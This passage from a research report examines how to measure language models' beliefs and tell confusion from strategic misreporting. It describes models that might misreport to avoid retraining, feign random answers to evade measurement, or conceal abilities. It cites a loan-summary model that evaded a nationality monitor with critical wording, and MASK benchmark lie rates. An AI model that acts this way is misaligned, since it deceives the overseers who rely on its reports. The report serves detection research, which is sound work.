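Paying for reports doesn't identify the belief either. Suppose someone believes E is 60% likely, and their utility is proportional to money but each dollar is worth half as much to them if E happens. If they are paid by the Brier score, they do best by reporting 43%. They would also switch at 43% on a matching-probability list. The paid report and the list would agree, but both would be 17 points below the person's actual belief.

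### Changing the prize or the bet

An experimenter can sometimes detect an outside stake by changing the size of the prize. The respondent with the hidden $300 would switch at the following points.

| Prize | Switching point |
|---|---|
| $1 | 4% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $10,000 | 56% |
| $1,000,000 | 60% |

A respondent with no stake would switch at 60% every time. Small prizes distort the switching point more here, because a dollar means much less to someone who already has $300. As the prize grows, the $300 matters less and the switching point approaches the real belief.

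*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) developed methods of this type for people whose utility has an upper limit. Tsakas objects that these methods require enormous or imaginary payments. Jaffray and Karni also proposed inferring the hidden payments from other choices and correcting for them, but this takes a lot of data and doesn't cover someone who cares about the event itself.

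Varying the prize can also expose some stakes that have nothing to do with money. In one of Baccelli's versions of the operation, the husband thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving. His utility equals the amount he wins if she lives and the square root of that amount if she dies, because he would become more cautious without her. He would switch at 91% for a prize of $100 and at 75% for a prize of $9.

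But if the event multiplies the value of every prize by the same factor, changing the prizes never moves the switching point. Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he is 90% likely to recover. If it is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she thinks he is 75% likely to. Changing the amounts can't show which of these she believes.

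Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. For instance, an experimenter could ask which bet the husband would prefer if the operation had a known 30% success rate. Language models readily answer such hypothetical questions, but the experimenter again has to trust what they say.

Tsakas instead keeps to ordinary bets and changes what they are about. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. Say this is 80%, and similar bets that count only if he stays paralysed give 40%. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

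0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50

so r is 25%. In her view, the chance that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%. He has a 50% chance of getting the placebo, so her probability of recovery without the drug is 5 / 50, or 10%.

For a model, the substitute could be the source of a prediction. The experimenter might tell the model that someone has predicted its retraining, and that this person is equally likely to be an insider or someone who guessed. Whatever the model's preferences about retraining, it has little reason to prefer one source over the other once the matter is settled. This is still an assumption, but it is easier to defend than assuming the model has no preference about being retrained.

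However, the method is sensitive to noise. If the woman's bets had given 75% instead of 80%, her inferred belief would have been 14% instead of 10%. The method is also unreliable if the respondent cares what the experimenter concludes. A model that wanted people to think retraining unlikely could also distort its bets on the source of the prediction if it understood what they were for.

### What a model could want

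If the prize adds nothing to a respondent's utility, d1 and d0 are both zero and every row is a tie. The respondent may still switch just once, at 60%, out of habit or because it treats the question as an exercise, but the prize gives it no reason to be truthful.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested language models with several currencies, including money, game tokens, GPU cores (the chips that run AI models) and changes to a model's internal activity that would make it more helpful. Some leading models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, largely ignored the currency and compared the numbers.

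A model that only compares the numbers in the prompt may be easier to measure in one respect. It treats the prize as equally valuable whether or not E happens, so outside stakes won't distort its answers. But its choices are no evidence that it wants the prize, and the prize won't discourage it from misreporting if it has some other reason to misreport.

Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A student in a laboratory can see the cash and ask earlier participants whether they were paid, but a model in a standard set-up has only the text of the promise, which an experimenter could write without meaning it.

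Doubt about payment does not change where a respondent switches if it applies equally to both options. Someone who thinks a bet has a 60% chance of winning, but that the experimenter pays only half the time, values both the bet and the known chance at half as much and still switches at 60%. Doubt about the random draw alone does change the switching point, so Schmidt, for example, has to assume that respondents trust the draw as well as want the prize. If the same person suspects that a stated 75% chance is really 60%, they will switch at 75%. A model that expects the developer to forget its promises after retraining will act as if the prize were worth less if it is retrained, just as it would if retraining changed its goals.

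One way around the lack of trust is to deliver the consequence immediately. Wang and colleagues did this in their transitivity test by having models carry out the task they had picked. A price list could similarly offer, as its prize, the chance to do a task that the model reliably prefers. E would have to be a factual claim that the experimenter can check on the spot, so this would not work for an event next month.

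Developers could also use the payoffs as rewards in training, so that the model makes higher-reward choices more often. This needs no assumption about what the model wants or trusts, but it changes the model whose beliefs the experimenter set out to measure, and it requires events with known outcomes.

A developer might instead offer a model compensation, such as computing time or a donation to a cause it favours, for disclosing that it has misreported. The model would have reason to accept if the compensation, discounted by its doubts about receiving it, was worth more to it than what it gained by misreporting. A refusal could therefore mean that the model had nothing to disclose, found the offer too small or didn't believe it. A confession is also ambiguous, because if the developer rewards every confession, a model that has always been honest does best by inventing one. The compensation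 therefore has to depend on evidence the developer can check.

### When a model recognises a test

Human participants know that they are in an experiment, but a model may have to guess whether it is in one. Its guess can change both its belief and its payoffs.

Suppose a prompt describes a company that is about to shut down a server, and the model thinks the shutdown is 60% likely if the story is true. If the model is also 90% sure that an experimenter made up the story, the chance that a real company will shut down a real server is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. An honest model could switch at 6% if it takes the question to be about the real world, and at 60% if it takes it to be about the story. An experimenter who got 60% from a direct question and 6% from a price list might suspect misreporting, when the model had only read the two questions differently. Telling the model that both questions are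 about what happens in the story would help.

A model that recognises a test also finds the prizes less believable, and it may start to care about what evaluators will do with its answers. Someone could ask the model how likely it is that the story is invented, but the question might make it suspicious, and its answer would be one more report to verify.

A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may not do so in situations it takes to be real. Even without this problem, Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do as agents in situations that matter for safety. If a model changes its answers only when the prompt mentions an evaluation, the change deserves separate attention, though it could come from a change in beliefs, a change in what is at stake or sensitivity to wording.

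### When explaining the incentives makes answers worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining a payment rule in full made people less likely to answer honestly. Students reported the known probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and their reports determined their chance of winning $8.

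When the chance of red was 80%, honestly reporting 80% gave a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue, or 84% on average. Reporting 70% gave chances of 91% and 51%, or 83% on average. The false report lowered the average chance of winning by one percentage point but raised the chance of winning with a blue urn by 15 points. Students who saw such figures often shifted their reports towards 50%.

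Students who were told only that honesty was in their interest, without the figures, made substantially fewer false reports and showed no pull towards the middle, so they evidently understood the question. Other students learned the incentives gradually from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports started equally low and rose to that of the fully informed group. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards the middle, but many reports were still false. In an earlier version of the paper, Danz and colleagues reported that only 15% of fully informed participants consistently told the truth.

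The distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition that had found men more overconfident than women. They found the same gap when they did not explain the incentives, but it disappeared from the reports when they did. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

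Matching probabilities seem to have the same weakness. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, gave 99 online participants known probabilities to report and explained the payment rule to about half of them. False reports were 23 percentage points more common among those who got the explanation but failed at least one of four questions about the rule than in the group that got no explanation. Among those who answered all four correctly, the difference was about one point, which could easily be chance. Careless people may be more likely to fail the questions and to make errors anyway, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the increase came from misunderstanding.

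Capable language models may handle the arithmetic better than these participants did. But a model can also infer from a long explanation of why honesty is the best strategy that someone is measuring its honesty, and that knowledge alone could change its answers. Testing models with and without the explanation, on probabilities stated in the prompt, would show whether the explanation helps.

### Goals and errors of reasoning

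The calculations so far assume that the respondent reasons well, but an observer of a real model knows neither what it wants nor how well it reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't determine both. They studied machines that learn people's goals by watching them, and their result holds even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

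They describe a person by two things. A reward function scores every action in every situation, and a planner turns those scores into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. Consider a model that states 60% and then refuses a favourable bet. Any of these descriptions could fit everything it ever does:

- It wants points and usually reasons well, but it misreads some bets.
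- It wants to do exactly what it does, including refusing this bet, and it reasons perfectly.
- It wants to lose points, and its reasoning goes wrong in a way that exactly reverses its aims.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as people would in most of science, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Descriptions in which the model wants nothing, or wants whatever it does, are about as short as possible because they need little more than a record of the behaviour. Reversing both the goals and the reasoning adds almost nothing to a program's length. A sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

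The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also give examples rather than a proof to support the claim that sensible descriptions are longer. The reversed description is still a serious difficulty, because it is about as simple as the sensible one and attributes the opposite goals.

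A false answer counts as strategic misreporting only if it serves a goal. If any goal is allowed, every inconsistent answer serves one, such as the goal of stating 60% whenever the question has a certain wording. Experimenters therefore have to say in advance which goals they consider plausible, such as winning a user's approval or avoiding retraining.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. With enough data, a few such assumptions might be sufficient to solve it.

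One such assumption is Yamin and colleagues' rule that utility may depend only on the action and the outcome. It is weaker than the assumption behind a price list, because it allows a result to be worth more in one state than in another. A stake that is the same in every case multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so a model's decisions still change in line with its beliefs, and an honest model still passes their tests. The disadvantage is that the tests only check whether a report could be sincere, and can't recover a belief of 60% from a switching point of 29%.

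Anyone who needs a number for the belief has to assume a value for d1/d0, and can show how much the resulting belief depends on that assumption. If the prize is worth the same whether or not E happens, a switching point of 29% means a belief of 29%. If the prize is worth twice as much when E happens, the same switching point means a belief of 17%, and if it is worth about a quarter as much, a belief of 60%.

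## Whether inconsistency separates confusion from strategy

Suppose an experimenter has dealt with outside stakes, so that a careful, honest respondent would switch at the probability they believe. Some models will still give answers that don't fit together, while the answers of others will fit perfectly. It is tempting to use this difference to separate confused models from those that misreport for a reason. The argument has two premises:

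1. Confused respondents contradict themselves.
2. Strategic respondents don't contradict themselves, or they do it in a way that gives them away.

If both are true, an experimenter can tell which kind of respondent they have from the pattern of contradictions.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue along similar lines about AI mistakes in general. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

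error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of the answers around their average. If the correct answer is 70% and a model always answers 30%, its squared error is 0.16, all of it bias. If it answers 50% half the time and 90% the other half, its average is correct and its squared error of 0.04 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and variance with being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

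The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Errors from larger Qwen3 models were less scattered than those from smaller ones on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

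A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a model can be biased because it lacks an ability, not because it has a wrong aim. By the paper's definition of coherence, a rock is extremely coherent, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. In a comment under the post, someone working on the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

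Applying the idea to beliefs is also difficult because bias is a departure from the correct answer, while misreporting is a departure from what the respondent believes. A model that wrongly believes a probability is 30% and sincerely reports it has the same bias as one that believes 70% and reports 30%.

### Confusion that looks like a preference

The first premise fails when someone misunderstands a task in the same way every time. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) gave people a card they could exchange for $2 and used the BDM method to measure how much they valued it. In this method, a seller names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the named price, the seller receives the offer, not the price they named. A seller therefore does best by naming $2, because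 asking for more only means missing some offers above $2.

The method did not recover the $2. The valuations looked like those economists often cite as evidence that people's preferences depend on how a choice is framed. Cason and Plott traced the gap to participants who had misunderstood the rules. Many seemed to think they were in a first-price auction, where sellers receive the price they name. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated these results.

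A made-up case shows how neat the mistake can be. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and $6, and a seller thinks they will receive the price a that they name. They expect to gain

(a − 2) × (6 − a) / 6

which is highest at a = $4. A buyer who makes the same mistake, and thinks they will pay their own bid b, expects to gain (2 − b) × b / 6 and so bids $1. An experimenter who assumed that both understood the rules would conclude that people value the card at $4 when they own it and $1 when they don't. Yet the seller would name $4 every time, and the buyer would bid $1 every time. Neither ever contradicts themselves.

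Misunderstanding doesn't explain every such gap. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015), in *Game form misconceptions are not necessary*, used a price-list version of the method and checked whether each participant understood it, partly by testing whether they correctly valued something with a known cash value. Among participants who passed, sellers still asked for more than buyers would pay. So the same pattern can come from a mistake, a real preference or both, and it took a separate test of understanding to find out which.

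The same kind of mistake can distort a measured belief. Someone who thinks E is 70% likely, but misreads "pays if E happens" as "pays if E does not happen", will switch at 30% on every matching-probability list about E. The experimenter could check for this by running the same list on an event with a stated chance of 70%. A respondent who also switches at 30% on that list has probably misread the bet.

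### Four respondents and one price list

The second premise concerns respondents who misreport on purpose. In the table below, four respondents believe that E is 70% likely. In each row, they choose between a bet that pays $100 if E happens and a known chance of winning $100.

| Known chance | Clear and honest | Noisy and honest | Misreports 30% cleanly | Feigns noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | bet | bet | bet | bet |
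| 15% | bet | bet | bet | bet |
| 25% | bet | bet | bet | bet |
| 35% | bet | bet | known | bet |
| 45% | bet | known | known | known |
| 55% | bet | bet | known | bet |
| 65% | bet | known | known | known |
| 75% | known | bet | known | bet |
| 85% | known | known | known | known |
| 95% | known | known | known | known |

The respondent who falsely reports 30% gives exactly the answers that an honest person who believed 30% would give, and the one who feigns noise gives the same answers as the one who is noisy and honest. An experimenter with only this list can't tell the members of either pair apart.

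Respondents can feign noise to avoid being measured, because experimenters often discard those who switch back and forth. Feigning noise costs $3.50, less than the clean misreport, which gives up $8 on average because the respondent takes known chances of 35% to 65% over a bet they think has a 70% chance of winning.

Repeating the list helps somewhat. If the feigner only scatters answers around 70%, a curve fitted to many repetitions will still be centred near 70%. To hide the belief, the feigner has to scatter answers around 30%, like a noisy respondent who believes 30%, or choose at random in every row, like someone who hasn't understood the question. If the feigner picks the bet in each row exactly as often as one of those honest respondents would, and draws each answer independently, no number of repetitions will distinguish the feigner from that respondent.

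People do use this strategy. Psychologists test for faked memory loss or faked sensory problems by asking a series of questions with two possible answers. Someone with a real impairment has to guess and gets about half right, while someone faking often avoids the right answers and scores worse than chance. But Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial proportion of fakers randomise their answers on purpose, and the test misses them. To look for traces of deliberate randomising, they asked 73 people to fake red-green colour blindness and examined, among other things, the runs of identical answers.

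A person who wants to look random has to make up a sequence, and may alternate too regularly. A language model might not have to make one up, because the software already draws its words partly at random. If the model gives "bet" and "known chance" similar scores, the choice between them will be truly random.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

The feigner in the table can imitate the noisy respondent, but the noisy respondent can't reliably imitate the clear one. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry, assuming that an AI agent's capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited".

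They write t ⊵ t′ if an agent of type t can pass every evaluation that an agent of type t′ can. The types that t can claim to be are then

C(t) = {t′ : t ⊵ t′}

Bergemann and colleagues compare this to certificates that an agent can withhold but not forge. Every type can pass as itself, and if t can pass as t′ and t′ can pass as t″, then t can pass as t″.

Suppose clear respondents can answer a difficult set of questions consistently and muddled ones cannot. A clear respondent can then pass as muddled by answering inconsistently, but a muddled one cannot pass as clear. Consistent answers are therefore evidence that the respondent is clear, but inconsistent answers could come from either type.

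The order ranks capabilities, not honesty. Two equally capable respondents can give the same answers even if only one is sincere. A perfect score on a hard test therefore makes confusion less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish honesty from skilful misreporting.

How reliably confusion produces inconsistent answers depends on the test. Someone who flips a coin in every row will almost never pass the switching-point check, but someone who always switches at the fourth row will pass every time without reading the question. A large set of logically related questions, worded differently and spread over separate conversations, is much harder to pass by luck or by a simple rule.

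### How a failed test can count against strategy

If consistency and deliberate misreporting both take some ability, strategic respondents may fail coherence tests less often than confused ones. A failure would then be evidence against strategy. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 respondents are strategic and 20% of them fail the test, while the other 900 are confused and 60% of them fail. Strategic respondents make up 10% of the group but account for only 20 of the 560 failures, or about 4%.

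| | Strategic | Confused | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
| Pass | 80 | 360 | 18.2% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds of strategy by 0.20/0.60, or one third, and a pass multiplies them by 0.80/0.40, or two. A contradiction is therefore evidence against strategic misreporting. A pass makes strategy more likely, but still unlikely overall, since more than four fifths of those who pass are confused.

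The example leaves out respondents who are clear and honest. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 respondents are strategic, 400 are confused, and 500 are clear and honest and fail 5% of the time. The strategic share is then 7.0% among those who fail and 11.2% among those who pass, so the test hardly changes the starting estimate of 10%.

Strategic respondents can also be more common among failures than among passes. If those in the first example often faked noise and failed the test 80% of the time, they would make up 12.9% of the failures and 5.3% of the passes.

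Repeating the test may not strengthen the evidence much. If every pass doubled the odds of strategic misreporting, five passes would raise the strategic share in the first example from 10% to 78%. But someone who passes because they misread every bet the same way will pass all five times, so the later passes add little evidence.

The calculation depends on how often strategic models fail, and nobody has a good estimate of that. To get one, researchers would need models or answers that they knew to be strategic. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

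Role-play is one reason a model might say something false. One prompt in MASK, a set of prompts for testing whether models lie, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and expression as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. It may not have meant to mislead anyone.

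A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make the model drop this identity. Its answers about which model it is would contradict those it gives in an ordinary conversation. Smith and colleagues think that the prompt probably did change the model's belief about itself, in which case both answers would be sincere. A model can therefore contradict itself between conversations without noise or any attempt to misreport.

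### Why contradictions are still worth looking for

Inconsistency can still be useful. A belief affects the answers to other questions, so someone who misreports it has to change those answers too to stay consistent.

Suppose a model believes there is a 70% chance that a company will shut down an old server this month (E), but reports 30%. It also thinks the company will buy a new server (F) with a probability of 80% if it shuts down the old one and 10% if it doesn't. Its honest probability of a purchase is

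0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 59%

If it really believed 30% for the shutdown, the figure would be 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31%. A model that misreports the shutdown but answers the other questions honestly will say 59%. The experimenter can then solve

0.80x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.59

and recover x = 70%, the belief the model was hiding. To prevent this, the model has to recognise every question that depends on the shutdown, in every conversation, and adjust its answer by the right amount.

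Research on human liars shows why the choice of questions matters. In earlier studies, liars were at least as consistent across interviews as people telling the truth. The usual explanation, according to *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016), is that liars try to repeat their story, while honest people try to remember what happened and make mistakes. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* adds that the type of inconsistency is a better sign of deception than inconsistency itself. In one experiment it describes, details that people gave in only one of two accounts were accurate about 90% of the time, while contradictory details were accurate 49% of the time.

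Masip and colleagues designed an interview to make it harder to repeat a story. Some participants carried out innocent tasks, while others committed a mock crime and then claimed to have done the tasks. The guilty participants could ask the experimenter for any information they thought they would need. The interviewer asked for quick answers, including some about minor details such as the colour of an office door, and repeated the interview without warning a week later.

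This time the liars were less consistent. A statistical model using consistency alone classified around 70% of participants correctly, compared with 54% for the interviewers' judgements. Accuracy rose to over 90% when the measure of consistency also accounted for evasive answers.

The comparison with language models is imperfect because the liars in this experiment had never seen the office door, so they had to invent a colour and remember it for a week. A model that misreports a probability already has the true figure and can calculate the false one from it.

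Random errors should fall in both directions, so errors that all favour the same conclusion need an explanation. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who seemed to be faking an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he picked the wrong set every time. Someone who was guessing would get ten in a row wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The suspect presumably had to know the right answer to avoid it so reliably, so his errors were evidence of the ability he seemed to be hiding.

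But 0.1% is the chance that someone guessing would make those errors, not the chance that the suspect was honest. Someone who thought the task was to pick the less valuable set would make the same errors. So would someone who picked the set with more coins, if that set was worth less each time. Tsuji's conclusion is reasonable for a suspect with an obvious motive, but it depends on ruling out such misunderstandings as well as chance.

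### Fixed policies, one-sided errors and coherence training

A model doesn't need to remember its false answers to repeat them. If it has a fixed policy of answering as though the chance of a shutdown were 30%, it can work out the same false figures in every conversation, including 31% for the purchase. Similarly, Smith and colleagues say that interrogating a model by asking a question in several ways often reveals what it believes, but may not be reliable if the model is keeping up a lie.

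This is a strong objection to asking the same question many times. It is weaker against questions only distantly connected to the shutdown, because the policy works only if the model notices the connection. An experimenter is most likely to find a contradiction by asking questions whose relevance is hard to see, after checking that the model answers similar questions consistently when it has no reason to misreport. Without that check, a contradiction may only show that the model is bad at the calculation.

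A fixed policy isn't necessarily strategic. Smith and colleagues distinguish a conditioned response from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks the other party believes. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to time in the garden, not because it wants its owner to believe it needs the toilet. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice will err consistently, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. In this report's terms, this is closer to confusion, since the errors depend on wording and serve no goal of the model's.

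Errors can even consistently favour the outcome a model was rewarded for without the model having planned them. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that an earlier team trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues expect that the model had learned a reflex, because its training was so narrow, even though its behaviour looks like concealment and every error favours the same nationalities. They say it would take further investigation to find out.

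One-sided errors are also common when there is nothing to gain from them. The commercial model Jev gave mutually exclusive labels probabilities that almost always added up to more than one. Cason and Plott's participants misjudged the value of a $2 card, and their errors resembled a well-known preference. An experimenter who finds one-sided errors should therefore check whether they disappear when a false answer has no benefit, and whether they reverse when the opposite answer would be more useful.

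Developers may also remove the contradictions. Andrews proposes using coherence tests in training as well as evaluation. The developer would penalise the model according to how badly its answers conflict. The questions could include several wordings of the same problem, so the model also learns not to change its answer with the wording. A second model could look for new questions on which the first is likely to fail.

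Such a penalty does not favor true beliefs over false ones. The model that reports 30% for the shutdown and 59% for the purchase can remove the conflict by raising the first figure to 70% or by lowering the second to 31%, and the penalty falls to zero either way. If it lowers the second, training has made the false report more consistent and removed the evidence that would have exposed it. Andrews accepts that a model with perfectly coherent answers could have any beliefs and goals, and says developers would still need other ways to train and evaluate it.

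Coherence can also improve as a side effect of training. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained models to forecast real events and found that the models' forecasts contradicted each other less, although the training didn't target contradictions. Similarly, when Yamin and colleagues trained small models on decisions, the models' choices fit their reports better.

If training reduced the failure rate in the invented example to 2% for both strategic and confused respondents, the strategic share would be 10% among those who failed and those who passed alike. The test would then not help distinguish the two groups, and an experimenter would have to vary something else, such as how much the model would gain from a false answer.

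## Tests that change the reason to misreport

If a false answer serves a goal, it should change when the goal changes. An experimenter can test this by giving a model the same evidence every time and varying who gains from which answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this incentive-sensitive evaluation. Its example is a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence shows a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or may be trying to keep the user engaged. The answer is the same in all three cases, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

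### Three conditions and a reversal

Suppose a coding model has written a program and must report the probability that the program will pass a hidden test. In separate conversations, the experimenter gives the model a matching-probability list about the same event, with a prize that is worth the same to the model whether or not the program passes. A manager sees the reported probability but not the list.

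- In the first condition, nothing depends on the report.
- In the second, the manager gives the model more computing time for its next task the higher the probability it reports.
- In the third, the manager gives it more time the lower the probability it reports, to help projects that are struggling.

A single cut-off at 50% would not work, because a model that believes 40% could then get the extra time in the third condition by telling the truth.

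The table shows four invented models that all believe 40% when they have nothing to gain. Each cell gives the average report, then the average switching point, over 50 runs.

| Model | Nothing to gain | High report pays | Low report pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports for gain | 40%, 40% | 70%, 40% | 15%, 40% |
| Always overstates | 55%, 40% | 55%, 40% | 55%, 40% |
| Noisy | 41%, 40% | 39%, 41% | 42%, 40% |
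| Changes both answers | 40%, 40% | 70%, 70% | 15%, 15% |

Let G be the report minus the switching point. The part of the gap that follows the incentive is

D = (G when a high report pays − G when a low report pays) / 2

For the first model, D is (30 + 25) / 2 = 27.5 percentage points. For the others it is 0, −2 and 0. If the standard deviation is 15 points for single reports and 10 points for switching points, the standard error of D is about 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce a D of −2 but not 27.5.

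The second model's reports are wrong by 15 points, but the error is the same whatever the model stands to gain, so it cancels out when the conditions are compared. Without the third condition, a model that reports 70% whenever anything is at stake would look like the first model.

The fourth model is harder to interpret because the incentive may have changed its belief, or the model may be misreporting on the list as well. The experimenter therefore has to compare each answer with the same answer in the first condition, as well as looking at the gap. Choosing the incentive by a coin toss and telling the model so helps, because the incentive then contains no information about the program and an honest model has no reason to change its estimate.

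Finding no change in a model's reports is also weak evidence of honesty, because the model may not care about the reward. *Artificial Effort* (2026) promised models 50 cents for each correct answer and found that such promises had no effect on accuracy. Models already doing their best could not have improved, so this doesn't show that rewards never affect reports. But an experimenter who offers computing time as a reward should first check that the model will give something up for it, for instance by choosing a duller task that earns more.

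### Ruling out suggestion, obedience and role-play

A shift that reverses when the incentive does could still have a cause other than the incentive. A prompt that talks about high probabilities might raise the model's estimate regardless of the reward. To measure this effect, the experimenter can keep the wording and add that the manager has already handed out all the computing time. Any shift that remains is not caused by the reward.

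The model might also read "you get more time if you report a high figure" as a request for a high figure. To distinguish obedience from strategy, the experimenter can have the user ask for a high figure when a low one earns more time. An obedient model would raise its reported figure, and a strategic one would lower it. A simpler version adds "Please give your honest estimate", which should bring an obedient model's report back to 40%.

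Role-play needs a different check. If the prompt casts the model as an ambitious engineer, it may answer as that character would. Ideally, the experimenter leaves the character out. Otherwise, the experimenter can tell the model that the role-play is over and ask again while the computing time still depends on the answer. A model that was only playing a part should return to 40%, while a strategic one still has a reason to report 70%.

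The remaining problem is to tell a strategy from a reflex. Smith and colleagues suggest watching whether the dog that whines at the door keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, which would point to a reflex. The equivalent test for the coding model is to have it report to a manager who already knows whether the program passed. A false report can't mislead that manager, so a strategic model should stop making false reports.

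*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) used controls of this kind on small open-weight models. Each model saw signals about a hidden fact with two possible values, and the prompt stated how reliable each signal was, so the correct probability was easy to calculate. When a user pressed for the other answer without adding evidence, Qwen2.5 7B switched 77% of the time and the 3B version 91%. Matched changes to the prompt's style or the user's prestige moved the answers 0% of the time, so the models were reacting to pressure and not to just any change in the text.

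But another of their controls suggests confusion. The 7B model switched 60% of the time when an expert disagreed with it, and 54% when the disagreement came from a user the prompt described as no more reliable than chance. The 3B model switched 92% of the time in both cases. These models seem to give far too little weight to a source's reliability, and a model with that fault would give in to pressure even with nothing to gain.

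No published study appears to have combined a price list for beliefs with a varied motive to misreport. Yamin and colleagues built part of a price list when they trained models to act on their own probabilities. Some of their prompts offered a choice between a sure 100 and a larger amount if the event happened, such as 400 for a threshold of 25%. Asking about the same case at many thresholds would produce a price list, though the results would depend on the model's attitude to risk. But each prompt used only one threshold, and the model had no reason to misreport. Other experiments have varied pressure, payoffs or audience, but have compared answers only with other answers.

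### Answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models say with and without pressure to say something false. They collected 1,500 cases, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They asked the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and twice more indirectly if there were only two possible answers. If the replies conflicted, they recorded no belief. A separate pressure prompt put the model in a situation where the truth was inconvenient. They counted the model's response as a lie if it made a definite claim that contradicted the model's neutral answers.

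Lie rates for the ten models listed range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations with training compute of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty). Another language model judged what each reply claimed, and its judgments led to the same result as human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases.

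These comparisons hold the fact constant, so they separate a lie from a mistake, but they are much less useful for finding out why the model lied. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include asking the model to continue an unfinished draft that contains falsehoods and directly requesting disinformation. A model that complies may just be following instructions. Ren and colleagues write that they built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check for it in each reply.

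When a model is sure of the answer, pressure can also cause it to misreport in only one direction. If it is sure that the poverty rate was above 5%, it can misreport only by denying this, so pressure towards the truth can't produce a lie. An uncertain event is more useful because a model that believes the event has a 40% chance can report a higher or lower number.

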